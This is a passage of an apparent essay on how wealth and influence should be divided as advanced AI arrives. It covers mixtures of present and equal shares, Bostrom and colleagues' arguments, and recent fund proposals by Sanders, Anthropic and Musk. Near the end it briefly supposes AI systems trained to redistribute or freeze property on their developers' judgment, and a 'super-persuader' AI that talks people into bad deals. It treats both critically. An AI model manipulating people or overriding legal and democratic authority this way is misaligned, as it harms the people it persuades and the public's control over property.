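The difference principle is less strict if we apply it to the amount of resources each person has. Suppose equal division among ten people would produce an economy of 1,000 units, or 100 each. Letting one talented investor control 30% would produce 2,000 units, and the other nine would have about 156 each. The principle then permits the inequality, though each of the nine has a smaller say in the future, 7.8% instead of 10%. Whether the extra 56 units make up for that is a further question, and Rawls would not allow people to give up political influence in exchange for more resources.

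The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also repeats an old objection to maximin, the rule of ranking options only by their worst outcome. Consider a world where seven billion people each have $366 a year, and another where all but one have $80,000 and that one has $365. Under maximin, the first world is better because its poorest person has one dollar more. This is a serious problem for a principle about income, but it matters less for shares with a fixed total, since giving the poorest person more influence can't make everyone else destitute unless the total also shrinks.

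### Mixing present and equal shares

A compromise could give each person a weighted average of his or her present share and an equal share:

new share = (1 − w) × present share + w × (1/n),

where n is the number of people and w is the weight on equality. With w at one half, the richest person in the ten-person world would have half of 75% plus half of 10%, or 42.5%.

| Weight on equality | Richest person | Next four, each | Poorest five, each | Poorest five, together | Gini coefficient |
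|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 5.75% | 0.4% | 2% | 0.76 |
| 1/4 | 58.75% | 6.8% | 2.8% | 14% | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 42.5% | 7.9% | 5.2% | 26% | 0.38 |
| 3/4 | 26.25% | 8.9% | 7.6% | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 |

The first half of the change multiplies each poor person's share by 13, while the second half less than doubles it. Once w passes about 0.38, the richest person has less than half of all influence, so the other nine could outweigh him if they acted together.

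The mixture might appeal to someone who isn't sure whether owners are entitled to what they have. If she thinks people are equally likely to be entitled to their present shares or to equal shares, the half-and-half mixture gives each person the average of the two.

But the mixture ignores how people came by their property. Claire has $5.15 million, Dana $200,000 and Tunde $20,000. Half weight on equality would leave Claire with $3.47 million, Dana with $995,000 and Tunde with $905,000. Dana would gain almost $800,000 at Claire's expense, even though Dana was offered the same shares and preferred cash, and Tunde would still have only about a quarter of what Claire has. It is hard to think of a theory of justice that recommends this split, and the argument for it is that people with different theories might all be able to accept it.

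Who is included in the mixture matters as much as the weight it gives to equality. Suppose two countries have equal populations, but average wealth in one is 16 times that in the other. Complete equality within each country would leave that ratio, and therefore the citizenship premium, unchanged. A worldwide mixture that gives equality half the weight would reduce the ratio to about 2.6.

### What the prospect of AI changes

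The philosopher Bostrom and his colleagues Dafoe and Flynn, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked how the prospect of AI far more capable than humans should change the weight that people, whatever their politics, already give to various aims. They did not try to find the correct theory of distribution, but several of their conclusions concern starting shares.

The first argument is about risk. If building such an AI could kill everyone, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of that risk. Bostrom and colleagues argue that fairness therefore requires giving her, and everyone else alive during the transition, part of the benefits if things go well. This supports making payments regardless of nationality, because people of every nationality bear the risk. It is less helpful for deciding how large the payments should be. Equal payments seem natural if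 everyone faces the same risk of death, but economists often value a risk by what people would pay to avoid it, and on that basis the rich would receive more.

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish *concentration*, in which wealth or power becomes more unequal, from *permutation*, in which who has it in the future depends less on who has it now. If the share of the richest of the ten rose from 75% to 90%, that would be concentration. If he swapped places with one of the poorest, the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.76 and the change would be pure permutation. They think AI makes extreme versions of both more likely. Machines could raise the share of income that goes to capital, and the first group to build a very powerful AI might gain control of everything. A few lucky bets could also change who is richest before other investors had time to react.

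Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who dislike such changes should value *continuity* with present holdings. Some people will dislike the changes because they expect to lose, and others because of their moral theory. Some people have neither reason. If the ten people drew new positions from an urn, each of the poorest five could expect an average share of 10% instead of 0.4%. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour the poor for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, and have no interest in a few of the poor changing places with the rich.

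That reply is fair, but it also shows that continuity supports present shares less than it seems to. The mixture reduces concentration and causes no permutation in their sense. At any weight below 1, new shares correlate perfectly with old ones, and the richest person stays richest. Someone who wants to avoid both kinds of upheaval could therefore accept a great deal of equalizing if it were done in an orderly way.

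Bostrom and colleagues also give a practical version of the veil of ignorance. Nobody knew when or where advanced AI would arrive, or who would build it, so most people had reason to agree in advance to share the gains, much as homeowners insure against fire. They apply this to power as well as money, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. The argument is weaker in 2026 than when they published it. Investors now have a fairly good idea which companies are ahead, so those companies' shareholders have less reason to agree to share the gains than they had in 2018.

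Finally, abundance makes it easier to be generous. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of its output could pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. If a state were rich enough, it might hardly matter whether it gave 1% of its income or 0.1%, but giving nothing would be a disaster for the poor. Bostrom and colleagues call the aim of avoiding this *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

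These considerations favor different starting shares. Continuity would leave the girl in Azerbaijan with almost nothing, while compensation for risk would give her a real share of the gains. Cheap generosity could partly reconcile the two by meeting her material needs while taking very little from anyone, but it would give her almost no control over the future. The veil of ignorance supports giving her more control than that, though perhaps only over her own life and surroundings. Continuity is also hard to combine with their wish for governments that can rewrite constitutions quickly, since people who can change the rules fast can also change who owns what.

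### Income or control

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify redistribution schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. They consider only how a government distributes the money it raises, not how much it raises.

| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
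| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Each person votes as a shareholder |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can stop particular machines | Each person can physically shut some capital down |

The order is rough, since a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than millions of scattered shareholders have. But the classification is useful here because it separates income from influence, and two schemes that pay the same amount can leave people with very different shares of influence.

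People might also need control to keep receiving money. Trammell and Ho consider a worry that Laine also raised, that states will stop supporting people whose labour they no longer need. Kill switches would give people a power similar to striking, but someone could use them to wreck essential equipment. Trammell and Ho think the worry may be too fatalistic, because every rich country already supports many elderly and disabled people who do not work.

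If control is worth having, people could buy shares with a basic income. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital instead. People may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership may endanger everyone, in which case each person's shares also protect other people. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than small owners can. The danger from concentrated ownership seems the most important reason when the concern is influence, because someone deciding whether to sell her shares has little incentive to consider how the sale affects the balance of power.

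### Proposals from governments and developers

The most ambitious recent proposal is a bill that the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, it would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. A 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. This resembles the half-and-half mixture, but it covers only one industry in one country, and citizens would not hold the shares themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* draws attention to the commissioners' power, which is a reasonable concern because moving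 half the votes in these companies to seven people might not spread influence very widely.

Developers have made their own offers. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, for a total of 15%. If each is measured as half of the original baseline, it would allow eighteen, for a total of 41%. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that the company has not explained the calculation or said who will be eligible for payments. Counting earlier pledges by founders and employees, about 20% of Anthropic's shares are due to go to the public good, according to The New Indian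 Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

Hours after Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk promised one share of SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, to every American child in 2027. The Straits Times' *Musk says he will gift SpaceX shares to ‘every kid in America’* (2026) put the gift at about $10.5 billion, or 1.5% of his stake in the company, and noted that he often proposes ideas that don't happen. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders to discuss a public fund that would own AI stock. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* says OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5% stake.

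| Proposal | Who would hold the capital | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund | Everyone in America |
| Anthropic's fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Not yet announced |
| Musk's pledge | The children | American children |
| Trump Accounts, which provide $1,000 each | The children | American children born from 2025 to 2028 |
| Stake that OpenAI discussed | The American government | Americans |

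Only Anthropic's fund might pay people in other countries, since the company has mentioned payments to "specific populations" without naming any. On Trammell and Ho's scale, the fund is close to philanthropy, because Anthropic would own it and the recipients would get no votes. Musk's pledge would transfer actual ownership, but very little of it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a part-owner to protect themselves against regulation and Chinese competition.

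Sanders defends his bill by arguing that AI is based on "the collective knowledge of humanity". If so, it is odd to pay only Americans, since Nigerians wrote some of the books and computer code too. The same dividend spread over the whole world would come to about $43 per person a year. American voters would give up nearly all of their $1,000, which may explain why nobody has proposed it. Tunde would gain nothing from the bill as it stands, and an American with no savings would move further ahead of him.

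### Whether developers may change the shares

If engineers at an AI company became convinced that Claire owes Tunde $2.5 million and trained their systems to move the money, even people who agreed about the debt might be alarmed, because nobody elected the engineers and Claire never had a chance to answer their argument. Others would disagree about the amount, since luck egalitarians alone could support figures from $75,000 to more than $2.5 million. If a company may redistribute influence whenever it is sure that justice requires it, a company with much worse ideas may do so too.

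The case for limiting alignment to making AI serve its users within the law is that legislatures can then tax and redistribute as voters decide. Leaving redistribution to legislatures also makes technical work easier, because researchers can make a system reliable without first agreeing about Dworkin's theory of equality.

One reply is that keeping present shares is also a choice. An AI that guards Claire's property against Tunde affects Tunde, and its developers decided that it should. They also decide who can buy the most capable systems and at what price. Politics, too, starts from the present distribution. If rich people have more influence over legislation, leaving the matter to legislatures gives them more say over whether they stay rich. Tunde has no vote in the country whose laws govern the leading companies.

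The reply is correct, but it doesn't make the two choices equally justified. A bank that honours its customers' balances is partly responsible for some customers being rich, yet it has much better authority to do this than to move money between accounts. It follows the same law as everyone else, and the law can change. But the bank could not justify locking the accounts so that no court or parliament could ever touch them. The same seems true of AI developers. If they have no authority to redistribute influence, they also have no authority to make its present distribution permanent. Systems that obey current property law, and keep obeying it after a legislature changes it, respect both limits, while systems trained to protect the present distribution itself would violate the second.

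That still leaves people in poor countries waiting for a political body that could help them. In the meantime, a developer such as Anthropic could reasonably give its own shares to people in other countries, because a company needs no special authority to give away what it owns.

Consent may also become a weaker safeguard. Bostrom and colleagues describe a possible "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. People who received equal shares might then sell them within days for very little. Bostrom and colleagues suggest treating an agreement as valid only if the person had her own capable AI adviser.

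### A baseline that people can revise

Unlike a permanent baseline, a provisional one divides influence only until people have had time to consider the matter, so it needs rules about how they may change it. If votes on revision go by share, the richest of the ten has 75% of them and can block any change. If each person has one vote, the other nine would gain from equal shares and could impose them. The richest would expect this and might refuse to accept the arrangement. He could have reason to agree to a definite mixture in advance, since he may prefer a guaranteed 42.5% to a 75% share that the others can vote away.

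Revision can also be gradual. If each of the ten people put 2% of their holdings into a pool every year, the pool was divided equally among them, and shares otherwise stayed steady, they would reach the half-and-half mixture after about 34 years. They could stop at any point if the results were bad. A tax on capital of the kind Trammell and Patel discuss could work this way, though like any such tax it would require governments to cooperate.

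Some decisions can't be undone. Once an owner has sent probes to a distant galaxy, a later vote on Earth may have no effect there. A provisional baseline therefore has to keep some resources in reserve. If people distribute only a fraction of the reachable resources according to present shares and later divide the rest equally, the outcome is again the mixture, with w equal to the fraction they reserved. Reserving half of the resources keeps a half-and-half division possible, and reserving 90% would still allow the richest person's share to fall to 16.5%.

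A reserve has drawbacks. Somebody has to guard it against people who would settle it before agreeing on how to divide it, and whoever guards half of the universe holds a great deal of power. Owners would also have to wait for resources they could have used at once. But if people expect to live for a very long time, or care about the distant future, a delay of a century matters little to them compared with being stuck with the wrong division.
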